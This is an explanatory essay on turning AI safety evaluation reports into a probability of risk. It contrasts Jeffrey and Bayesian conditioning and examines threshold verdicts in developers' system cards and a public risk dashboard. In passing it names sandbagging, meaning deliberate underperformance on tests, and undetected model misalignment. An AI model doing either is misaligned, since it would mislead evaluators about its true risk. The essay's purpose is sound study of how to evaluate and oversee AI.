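# Combining AI safety evaluations into one risk estimate: Jeffrey conditioning, Bayesian updating and the order of the evidence

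## Evaluation reports and two rules for revising a probability

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Capability evaluations test what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or talk a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and outside companies evaluate them too. Someone then has to judge from the reports how much risk the model poses. If they express that judgement as a probability, or even as a phrase like "probably not dangerous", they need a way to revise a probability as the reports come in.

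Philosophers and statisticians have studied two rules for revising a probability. Bayesian conditioning applies when one learns a fact for certain. Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1957, applies when evidence shifts probabilities without making anything certain. The choice of rule matters to anyone combining several reports, because the order of the evidence can affect the result in Jeffrey conditioning but not in Bayesian conditioning, as Diaconis and Zabell observed in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982).

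### What comes out of an evaluation

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 descriptions of laboratory experiments that went wrong and ask it to find the fault in each. They record the passes and failures and calculate a score, perhaps 72 percent. Then someone usually writes a verdict: that the model troubleshoots about as well as a specialist, that it probably does, or that the evaluators now think there is an 80 percent chance it does.

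The score omits some of the information in the list, since two models can both get 72 while failing entirely different questions. The verdict omits more, but it also reflects information that isn't in the list, such as what the evaluators know about similar models, how hard they think the questions were and how much they trust their own set-up.

An evaluation score records how one model answered certain questions, under certain prompts and with certain tools. The capability is what the model could do for someone making a serious effort to use it. A model may score well without the capability because the questions and their answers were in its training data. It may also have the capability but score badly, either because the elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's best performance on a test) was weak or because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.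 A reader can therefore be quite certain of the score and still unsure about the capability.

### A model with two capabilities

Take an invented model, with invented numbers, and two statements about it. K is "the model has expert troubleshooting knowledge". A is "it can carry out long tasks alone". The danger, D, is that the model could see a harmful project through from start to finish; assume that this takes both K and A, and nothing else. Before any report arrives, an assessor holds these probabilities:

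| | A true | A false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| K false | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A probability here is a degree of confidence, from 0 for an impossibility to 1 for a certainty. The assessor gives K and A a probability of 0.4 each, and gives D, the cell where both hold, 0.3. A probability can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. For K, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3.

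A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of A given K, or p(A | K), is the share of the K row in which A also holds, which is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If K is false, the probability of A is only 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. The assessor evidently expects the two capabilities to occur together, as one might with a model that is either strong or weak all round. If K and A were unrelated, D would have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, about half of what the assessor gives it. Because of this link, a test of troubleshooting also provides indirect evidence about long tasks.

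A partition is a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. "K" and "not K" form a partition, as do "A" and "not A", and the four inner cells of the table form a finer one.

Two reports now come in. Report 1 covers a troubleshooting test and raises the probability of K from 0.4 to 0.8. Report 2 covers long tasks and lowers the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.3. Each change is what that report alone would warrant for a reader who starts from the table.

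### Bayesian conditioning and its conditions

On learning for certain that E is true, Bayesian conditioning replaces the probability of every statement H by its probability given E. With p for the old probabilities and q for the new ones:

q(H) = p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E)

The assessor removes every possibility in which E is false, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. If the assessor somehow became certain of K, they would remove the bottom row of the table, and the two cells in the top row would rise from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.25.

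Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for the rule of conditioning on E. The new probability of E must be 1, and the probability of everything else given E must be the same after the change as before it. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, discusses an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If a simply conditions on "b will be executed", a's own chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had named c, so a could have reached that figure without asking. The mistake is to take E to be "b will be executed" when a has learned that the jailer *named* b, and how much that should change a's probability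 depends on how the jailer picks names.

Readers of evaluations can make the same mistake. If a developer runs a test ten times and publishes the most reassuring run, the fact to condition on is that the most reassuring of ten runs gave this result. That is much weaker evidence than the same result from a single run.

Conditioning on E is also difficult in practice, because one must already have a probability for E, and for E together with each H. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of someone thinking about three trials of a new surgical procedure, with a probability for each of the eight possible patterns of success and failure. A colleague mentions that another hospital has done the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This news is relevant, but it does not correspond to any set of the eight patterns. The person could imagine a larger set of possibilities that includes the news, assign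 probabilities as though they had not heard it, and then condition on it. Diaconis and Zabell call this retrospective conditioning and warn that it can be extremely difficult psychologically. An assessor who opens a report without having considered how likely the evaluators were to write what they wrote is in much the same position.

### Observation by candlelight

An everyday case led Jeffrey to a different rule. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, call it "observation by candlelight". Someone glimpses a tablecloth in a poorly lit room. In the version that Schwarz (2018) retells in *Imaginary Foundations*, the viewer ends up with probability 0.6 that the cloth is green and 0.4 that it is blue. The viewer hasn't learned the colour for certain. Perhaps they have learned for certain that the cloth looked a particular way, but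 hardly anyone could describe that look, and nobody had a probability for it beforehand. As Jeffrey put it, "the senses are not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences for us to condition on.

Jeffrey also discussed a case from Diaconis and Zabell about a recording of Shakespeare. A listener knows that the speaker is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is about 90 percent sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound justifies the change, and Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in the listener's being unable to say what it is.

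His answer was to let the new probabilities themselves be the input. Let E₁, E₂, … , Eₙ be a partition, and suppose that the evidence leads someone to new probabilities q(E₁), q(E₂), … , q(Eₙ), which sum to 1. Then for every statement H:

q(H) = p(H | E₁) q(E₁) + p(H | E₂) q(E₂) + … + p(H | Eₙ) q(Eₙ)

or, more compactly, q(H) = Σᵢ p(H | Eᵢ) q(Eᵢ). This is Jeffrey conditioning. Each old conditional probability stays as it was, and the new probabilities of the alternatives serve as weights. Bayesian conditioning is the special case in which one alternative, say E₁, gets a new probability of 1. The others then get 0, every term but the first vanishes, and what remains is q(H) = p(H | E₁).

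*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) contains an example from Joseph Halpern. An object is red, blue or green with probability 0.2 each, or yellow with probability 0.4. After a quick look in dim light, the viewer assigns 0.7 to "green or blue" and 0.3 to "red or yellow". Green and blue were equally likely before, so each gets 0.35. Yellow was twice as likely as red, so yellow gets 0.2 and red gets 0.1. The probability of yellow has halved, although the viewer formed no separate opinion about yellow.

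The same method works for the surgical example. The colleague's figures carry no information about the order in which the next three operations will succeed or fail. So we can group the eight patterns by number of successes (none, one, two or three), use the figures to choose a new probability for each group, and keep the proportions within each group unchanged.

The example of a glimpse by candlelight doesn't fit AI evaluations well when the raw results are available, because anybody can write down a list of passes and failures exactly and be certain of it. The example fits much more closely when an assessor receives only the verdict. "We now think it 80 percent likely" gives a probability without the observation that produced it, and Jeffrey's rule takes probabilities of that kind as its input.

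### Rigidity

Jeffrey's rule rests on one substantive assumption. The new probabilities must satisfy q(H) = Σᵢ q(H | Eᵢ) q(Eᵢ), by the law of total probability. Jeffrey's formula replaces the new conditional probabilities, q(H | Eᵢ), with the old ones, p(H | Eᵢ). This is legitimate exactly when the two are equal for every statement H and every alternative Eᵢ, a condition known as rigidity. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* describes rigidity as a judgement that one has learned nothing that would change those conditional probabilities.

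The word "rigid" comes from mechanics. In a chapter called *Decision*, Jeffrey compares constant conditional probabilities to the rigid rods of an idealised machine, which pass on motion without bending. He adds that the assumption holds only within rough bounds, like the load limit of a bridge. In the example of the Shakespeare recording, let H be the statement that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks H is likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if it is Gielgud, and hearing the voice changes neither opinion. H becomes less probable only because the listener now thinks the reader is more likely to be Gielgud.

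*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* makes clear that Bayesian conditioning also needs rigidity, the second of the two conditions that the prisoner overlooked. The two rules differ in whether the evidence makes one alternative certain.

Rigidity always holds if the partition is so fine that each alternative settles every question, as the four cells do for K, A and D, because the conditional probabilities are then all 0 or 1 and cannot change. But using the rule then means writing down a complete set of new probabilities, which Jeffrey conceded is starting over. The rule saves work only with a coarser partition, where rigidity can fail.

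Critics also object that the rule does not determine where the new probabilities come from. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in correspondence with Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz reports that nobody has since found a plausible general answer. The gap may be tolerable in the tablecloth example, but an assessor who assigns K a probability of 0.8 in a risk judgement should be able to say why it is not 0.6, and the formula does not help with that.

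### The first report, by both rules

Report 1 raises the probability of K to 0.8. Jeffrey conditioning on the partition "K" and "not K" needs only that number and the old conditional probabilities of D, which were 0.75 given K and 0 given not K. So the new probability of D is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Now suppose the assessor has the result itself and not just the 0.8: the model passed the test. Suppose also that a model with K would pass with probability 0.90, and a model without K with probability 0.15, whether or not A is true. Statisticians call these two figures likelihoods. The overall probability of a pass was then 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.45. Conditioning on the pass gives K a probability of 0.36/0.45 = 0.8, and gives D a probability of 0.90 × 0.30/0.45 = 0.6. The two rules agree on every cell of the table as well:

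| After report 1 | A true | A false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K true | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| K false | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.633 | 0.367 | 1.000 |

The pass multiplied the odds on K by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. Six is the ratio of the likelihoods, 0.90 to 0.15, so a test with likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.10 would have had the same effect.

The two rules would also agree with other numbers. Schwarz points out that a Jeffrey update gives the same result as conditioning on a signal, here the pass, if its new probabilities for the alternatives are the ones the signal implies. This equivalence depends on rigidity, which Munk and colleagues express as a requirement that the evidence not also alter the probabilities of other things given each alternative. The example meets this requirement because the chance of a pass depends only on K.

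It is easy to break. Suppose the troubleshooting test is long, which gives an advantage to a model that can also work alone for hours. Among models with K, let the chance of a pass be 0.95 if A is true and 0.75 if it is false. The average chance given K is still 0.90, and the probability of K still rises to 0.8. But Bayesian conditioning now gives D a probability of 0.95 × 0.30/0.45, or about 0.63, while Jeffrey conditioning on K alone still gives 0.6. The gap is small, and it arises entirely because the assessor treated the report as evidence about K alone and discarded what it showed about A.

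A Jeffrey update can also be recast as a Bayesian one. Diaconis and Zabell proved that new probabilities can arise from old ones by conditioning, in some enlarged set of possibilities, if and only if there is a limit to the factor by which any possibility's probability has grown. Such a limit always exists when there are finitely many possibilities and none started at 0. In report 1 the largest factor is two, for the cells where K is true. The event conditioned on must therefore have had a probability of at most one half, and the pass meets this requirement at 0.45. So for a single report like this, an assessor loses nothing by using Jeffrey's rule, provided that the 0.8 is sound and rigidity holds.

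Report 2 is harder to apply. Its evaluators lowered the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.3, but an assessor who has read report 1 now puts it at about 0.63. K and A tend to go together, so the probability of A has risen even though nobody has yet tested the model on a long task. Setting it to 0.3 now would more than halve it. Should the assessor do that, or make only a modest reduction comparable to the evaluators'? Would a colleague who read the reports in the opposite order arrive at the same probability for D?

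## How developers and institutes turn test results into a risk judgement

Jeffrey's rule needs a probability, but the reports that large AI developers publish tend to conclude with a yes or no about whether a model has crossed a threshold, or with a phrase such as "low risk". Outside groups have also reduced test results to a single score. An assessor who wants to combine these reports has to work out how each developer or group reached its conclusion and how much the tests contributed to it.

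### A verdict on biological weapons

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the full process from tests to verdict in one risk area. Anthropic has since released newer models but reached the same verdict on them.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, Anthropic asks whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2. The evidence on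 CB-2 was as follows:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Specialists develop weapon scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from the biologists; two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0; nobody gave it 4 |
| Biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant specialists |
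| Anthropic's own science fellows try to design a harmful agent | Plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps |
| The model predicts how well RNA sequences work and designs new ones | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants at both |
| The model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a simple use of a specialised protein model |

Anthropic set numerical benchmarks for only the last two tests. The model passed the virus shell benchmark and the lower of the two RNA benchmarks. The higher RNA benchmark requires the model's average to beat the best human participant. On prediction, one of the model's eight runs did. Anthropic regards both tests as measuring something necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability, so passing them did not establish that the model has it.

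Such a test is informative mainly when the model fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CB-2 model would certainly pass and that a model without CB-2 would pass 80 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds on CB-2 by 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises a probability of 0.20 to about 0.24, while a failure would lower it to 0.

The verdict depended on a list of weaknesses, two of which Anthropic had already counted against the previous model, Mythos 5. That model seldom produced ideas that reviewers found new, and its strategic judgement was poor, so it built on whatever plan a user proposed and missed how errors compound. Red teamers, who try to draw harmful help out of a model, found two more weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited, and it gave unhedged estimates and drew up plans that ignored the stated limits on space and staff. The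 argument is that a model able to stand in for a world-class specialist would not have these faults, so Mythos 5.1 cannot fill that role.

The argument is sensible, but its strength depends on how certain the faults are. The red teamers generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version's faults were somewhat worse. It saw similar faults in the final model, but writes that the doubt modestly lowers its confidence. A reader cannot tell whether "modestly" means a drop from 95 percent to 90 or from 80 to 65. Better prompting and tools also reduced the faults somewhat.

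Anthropic gives no prior probability in this reasoning, no weight for any test and no rule for combining the results, but its verdict on the previous model serves partly as a prior. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on Mythos 5 and then asks whether the improvement removes the weaknesses that disqualified Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, compares the new model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same verdict.

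### Thresholds that rule a capability in or out

OpenAI also uses thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if the model meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The other is that it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the Critical level.

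The word "either" affects the probability of crossing such a threshold. If an assessor gives the two conditions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that the model crosses the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.5. It is 0.3 if the less likely condition holds only when the other does, and 0.5 if the two never hold together. So a model can be unlikely to meet each condition and still have an even chance of crossing. The exact value depends on how the conditions are linked, just as the probability of D depended on the link between K and A.

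Small differences in measurement can matter a good deal when a score is close to a numerical benchmark, even though such benchmarks look firmer than conditions stated in words. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task for which Anthropic's benchmark was 0.80. On a separate set of virology questions, Anthropic updated its testing software and rescored two older models. Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but someone who saw only the ranking could easily have read meaning into it.

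The CB-1 label also can't be converted into a probability without knowing how cautious the company applying it was. Anthropic says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as though they do. This is a decision about precautions. A cautious company might apply the label when the probability is 0.2, while a more relaxed one might wait until it is 0.7.

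Anthropic's policy now appears to give thresholds a smaller role. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for an earlier Claude model, version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026) puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic describes its process in similar terms. The company still tests models against thresholds, but where it believes that its safeguards keep the risk low, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed one. It also publishes regular reports on the risk from all its models together, and uses each system card to explain how a new model changes that assessment. The policy still includes thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes.

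### Overall judgement

The August report also builds an overall judgement in stages. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning roughly that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, sets out eight main claims, several graded in words. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. Each of these four is graded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

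Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20 percent, and that each line of evidence alone would lower someone's probability from 50 percent to 20 percent. Each line then multiplies the odds by 1/4. If the four lines are related only through their bearing on the claim, together they multiply the odds by 1/256, and the probability falls to about 0.4 percent. If all four rest on the same observation, it stays at 20 percent. Either result could be reported with a phrase containing "unlikely", though they differ by a factor of about fifty.

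Describing risk in phrases also hides the size of a revision. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. An assessor who wanted to combine this change with other evidence would also need to know whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold.

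Outside evaluators supply some of the evidence for these judgements. Before the release of Opus 5.5, one such evaluator, METR (2026), examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days. It worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

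METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic describes the external testing as "consistent with" its determination about AI research. This is a fairly weak claim, because a finding is consistent with a conclusion as long as the conclusion does not rule it out. The finding supports the conclusion only if it is more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false. An assessor has to read METR's findings to judge how much they support Anthropic's determination.

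### What result would have changed the verdict?

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for these risk assessments but ultimately decides by "vibes". He was responding to the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In an exercise with teams of scientists, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again ruled out CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most decisions made this way are good, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

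The estimate of 15 days affected Anthropic's verdict only if a different estimate, such as 60 days, would have changed it. In that case, 15 days is evidence against CB-2, and readers could have seen how strong that evidence was if Anthropic had stated beforehand what figure would change its verdict.

Anthropic had given part of an answer in the card for Mythos 5.1. The company argues there that automated tests are bounded tasks and may miss both broad gains in ability and the complications of using a model in real research, so it also relies on experts' reports. This explains why no single score could decide the matter, but not why the company couldn't have described in advance what pattern of scores and expert ratings would persuade it.

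Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic's habit of comparing each model with its predecessor gives some reason to worry about gradual change too. If Anthropic always judges that a model falls short when it is only modestly better than one that fell short, it could reach the same verdict after any number of modest improvements. The list of disqualifying weaknesses offers some protection because it sets a standard that doesn't change with each release. But Anthropic reported only that Opus 5.5 had failed to improve on "several" of these weaknesses, so it is unclear how many must disappear before the verdict changes.

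Mowshowitz disagrees with the verdict itself on automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had not reached that threshold, partly because internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. The central estimate is just short of a doubling and the upper one is well beyond it. A yes-or-no verdict cannot express that uncertainty, which a probability could convey fairly well.

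### Scores

A published formula avoids the complaint about hidden reasoning because anyone can check how it turns test results into a risk judgement. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard built around four risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The dashboard is a research project, not an official EU tool, and covers 18 models using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks.

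The researchers first put each item to a model in its original wording, but leave that result out of the score because the item may have been in the model's training data. They then paraphrase the item, change its level of formality, reframe the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. They also embed the item in a realistic scenario with background documents and some pressure to complete a task. They give each response a safety score, where higher is safer.

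Users can combine the results in two ways. One averages over the varied versions and the scenarios. The other keeps only the lowest score for each item and averages those minima, so a model that handles four versions safely and the fifth badly gets the fifth version's score for that item. Switching to this worst-case method lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. It can also distinguish models with similar averages. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are about 49 and 36.

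Part of any such drop comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. If a model responds safely 95 percent of the time, at random, to every version of every item, its average score is 95. The chance that it handles all five versions of an item safely is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so its worst-case score is about 77. It loses 18 points without having any particular weak spot, and would lose more if the researchers added more versions. The gap between the two scores therefore does not by itself reveal a hidden flaw, though the lower score may still be the relevant one for somebody worried about attackers who try repeatedly.

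The worst-case method is also sensitive to faulty rewording. If a rewrite accidentally becomes a different request and the model does badly on it, that score counts for the whole item. A human judge found that 83 percent of a sample of reworded items and scenarios kept the original harm, but only 67 percent of those about manipulation did.

The last step brings in capability. With s for the safety score and c for the model's score on a general index of capability, both out of 100, the combined score is a weighted geometric mean:

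score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets the weight w with a slider. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only lack of capability counts. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 scores the square root of 80 × 40, or about 57, at w = 0.5. An invented weaker model with s = 60 and c = 20 scores lower at w = 0, with 60 against 80, but higher at w = 0.5, with about 69 against 57. The weaker model scores higher once the weight exceeds about 0.29, and the test results don't determine whether the weight should be above or below that.

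The order in which the results arrive does not affect this score, because averages and minima do not depend on order. This is convenient, but it does not show that the formula is a good one, since many bad formulas share the property. The score is not a probability of harm, so a score of 57 does not mean a 43 percent chance of disaster. A probability of harm would have to refer to a particular event and take account of who uses the model, what they are trying to do and which safeguards are in place. Emmerson and colleagues caution that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 reported that they understood what the score represents, but only 10 reported that they understood what it does not represent.

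### Reading results one after another

The order in which people receive information can affect their judgement. In a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, one group of students heard a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse order and formed a less favourable impression. The students were judging a stranger's character, so the experiment does not show how large the effect might be among specialists reading test reports.

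Early results can influence how evaluators read later ones. Anthropic generally tests several versions of a model during training, and bases its final decision on the trend as well as on the version it intends to release. Staff who follow that process will have formed an impression of the model well before the last results come in. If an alarming early result makes them read a later, ambiguous one as alarming too, they have misjudged the later result. The outcome of Jeffrey conditioning can depend on the order of the evidence even when evaluators judge every result correctly.

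## Deciding what a report says: a result, a strength of evidence or a final probability

Before applying any rule to a report, an assessor has to decide what the report's numbers mean. Suppose the evaluators who tested the invented model's troubleshooting publish a single sentence: "We are 80% confident that the model has K." The assessor, who gave K a probability of 0.4 before reading the report, can interpret the sentence in three ways.

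A report that K is 80 percent likely may summarise a result, such as when the model passed a test and the evaluators drew that conclusion from the pass. The assessor should then ask for the result and condition on it.

A report may describe the strength of the evidence. The evaluators then mean that their observations are four times as probable if the model has K as if it lacks K, regardless of what anyone believed about the model beforehand. The assessor multiplies the odds on K by four, from 2:3 to 8:3, and gets a probability of about 0.73.

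The report may instead give the evaluators' final probability, which already includes everything they knew about the model before the test. An assessor who accepts that probability sets K to 0.80 and uses Jeffrey conditioning.

The danger D, which needs both capabilities, has a probability of 0.60 if the 80 percent is a final probability and about 0.55 if it is a strength of evidence. The gap is modest here, but an assessor who began with only 0.05 for K would end at 0.80 with a final probability and 0.17 with a strength of evidence. Some percentages change the probability of K on only one reading. "We are 50% confident" raises K from 0.4 to 0.5 as a final probability, but as a strength of evidence it is 1:1 and leaves K at 0.4. "We are 40% confident" changes nothing as a final probability, but lowers K to about 0.31 as a strength of evidence.

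### Pearl's rule

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a rule for evidence that comes as a strength. One imagines an extra observation, known as virtual evidence, whose probability depends only on which alternative in a partition E₁, … , Eₙ is true. Nobody has to describe the observation. It is enough to choose a number λᵢ for each alternative, proportional to how probable the observation would be if that alternative were true. Bayesian conditioning on the imagined observation then gives:

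q(H) = [λ₁ p(H and E₁) + … + λₙ p(H and Eₙ)] / [λ₁ p(E₁) + … + λₙ p(Eₙ)]

Only the ratios between the λs matter, since doubling them all doubles both the numerator and the denominator. If λ is 4 for K and 1 for not K, the denominator is 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, and the probability of D is 4 × 0.30/2.2, or about 0.55. Updates of this kind commute, meaning that their order doesn't change the result.

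In an example from *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, the two readings differ much more. One percent of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't, so about 5.9 percent of all tests are positive. Somebody sees a result in the dark and is 80 percent sure it is positive. The probability of disease is then about 12 percent by Jeffrey's rule and about 3 percent by Pearl's.

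The readings differ because a positive result had a probability of only 5.9 percent before the glimpse. Jeffrey's rule raises that to 80 percent, which implies that the glimpse favours "positive" by about 64 to 1. On Pearl's reading, the glimpse favours "positive" by 4 to 1, which raises the probability only to about 20 percent. With two alternatives, the readings give the same answer when both were equally likely beforehand, and differ more as one becomes less likely than the other.

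*Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (Di Lavore, Román and Széles, 2025) describes a case in which a third of people have an illness and the prior probability of a positive result is 58 percent, close to one half. An unclear result, which means "positive" 75 percent of the time, puts the probability of illness at 5/13 by Pearl's rule and 13/35 by Jeffrey's, or about 38 and 37 percent. Someone calculating quickly could easily miss that the two figures are answers to different questions. Many dangerous capabilities seem improbable before testing, so assessments of them may well be closer to the disease example.

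### Whose prior is in the number?

Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence can each reproduce the other's answer. An assessor converts new probabilities into virtual evidence by dividing each by the old one, so λᵢ = q(Eᵢ)/p(Eᵢ). Moving K from 0.4 to 0.8 gives 0.8/0.4 = 2 for K and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for not K, a ratio of 6:1. To get inputs for Jeffrey's rule from virtual evidence, the assessor multiplies each old probability by its λ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the same old probabilities, a ratio of 4:1 gives 8/11 for K and 3/11 for not K. Munk and colleagues regard the translation as a computational convenience, because the two inputs still mean different things.

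The translation also needs a prior, and the evaluators' prior may differ from the assessor's. The computer scientists Chan and Darwiche, whom *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* quotes on this point, observe that Jeffrey's input describes the effect of the evidence on someone's beliefs. That effect depends on what the person believed before as well as on the evidence. Pearl's input describes the strength of the evidence alone. The same "80%" can therefore conceal very different tests:

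| Evaluators' probability for K before the test | Likelihood ratio that takes them to 0.80 | Where that ratio takes an assessor who starts at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16:1 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 6:1 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 4:1 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 1.7:1 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 1:1 | 0.40 |

If evaluators were 80 percent confident in K both before and after the test, they learned nothing about K from it, so the test gives the assessor no reason to change their own probability for K.

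Setting the probability of K to 0.80 means deferring to the evaluators, which makes sense if they know everything about K that the assessor knows. Some engineers design systems of software agents in which one agent must replace its own probability for a shared variable with another's. Deferring is a poor policy for an assessor who knows something the evaluators missed, such as that the test questions were in the model's training data. Treating the 80 percent as fresh evidence with a strength of 4:1 counts a developer's test twice if the assessor has already counted it and it contributed to the evaluators' confidence.

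### What each update improves

Jacobs (2021), in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, proved that the two rules improve different quantities. The setting has a hidden state, a prediction about something observable, and evidence about the observable. Pearl's update never lowers the average of the λs under the prediction, which loosely means that it makes the evidence more probable. Jeffrey's update never increases the relative entropy between the reported distribution and the prediction. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. For reported probabilities r(y) and predicted probabilities p(y), it is

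Σ r(y) ln[r(y)/p(y)],

which is 0 if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Jacobs illustrates this with a teacher whose mood affects the marks they expect. The teacher is initially optimistic with probability 1/2 and pessimistic with probability 1/8. Then no pupil scores above 5 out of 10. Pearl's update raises the average weight of the evidence from 0.075 to 0.104, while Jeffrey's reduces the relative entropy from 1.34 to 1.09. Both give similar probabilities for the teacher's mood, with pessimism at about 25 percent. But neither rule reliably achieves what the other does. In a second example, Pearl's update slightly increases the relative entropy and Jeffrey's slightly lowers the average weight.

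These theorems don't show which reading of a sentence is correct. Coming closer to the reported distribution is good if that distribution is a fact, like the marks of a whole class. If it is somebody's opinion about one model, coming closer just means agreeing with them more.

A shorter proof by Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, makes it clearer which setting suits Jeffrey's rule. They treat the reported distribution as the frequencies in a series of observations, each with its own hidden cause drawn from one unknown population. Jeffrey's update is then a single step of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for estimating the make-up of such a population.

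People easily confuse a population with an individual. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) sent about a hundred colleagues in AI and statistics a question about a disease that 5 percent of people have. The test is positive for 90 percent of the ill and 40 percent of the healthy, and three tests give two positives and a negative. Jacobs asked how probable that outcome was and how probable the disease is now, but did not specify whether all three tests were on the same person.

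Seventeen people replied. Their answers to the first part fell into two groups, corresponding to 0.31 if each test is on a new person and 0.29 if all are on the same person. For the second part, several used Pearl's rule and nobody used Jeffrey's, though some had taken Jeffrey's approach to the first part. The survey was informal, but the choice it tested matters. If the tests are on one person, the likelihoods multiply and the probability of disease falls from 5 percent to about 4.3 percent. Jeffrey's rule instead takes a weighted average of the separate updates, two-thirds for "positive" and one-third for "negative", and the probability rises to about 7.3 percent.

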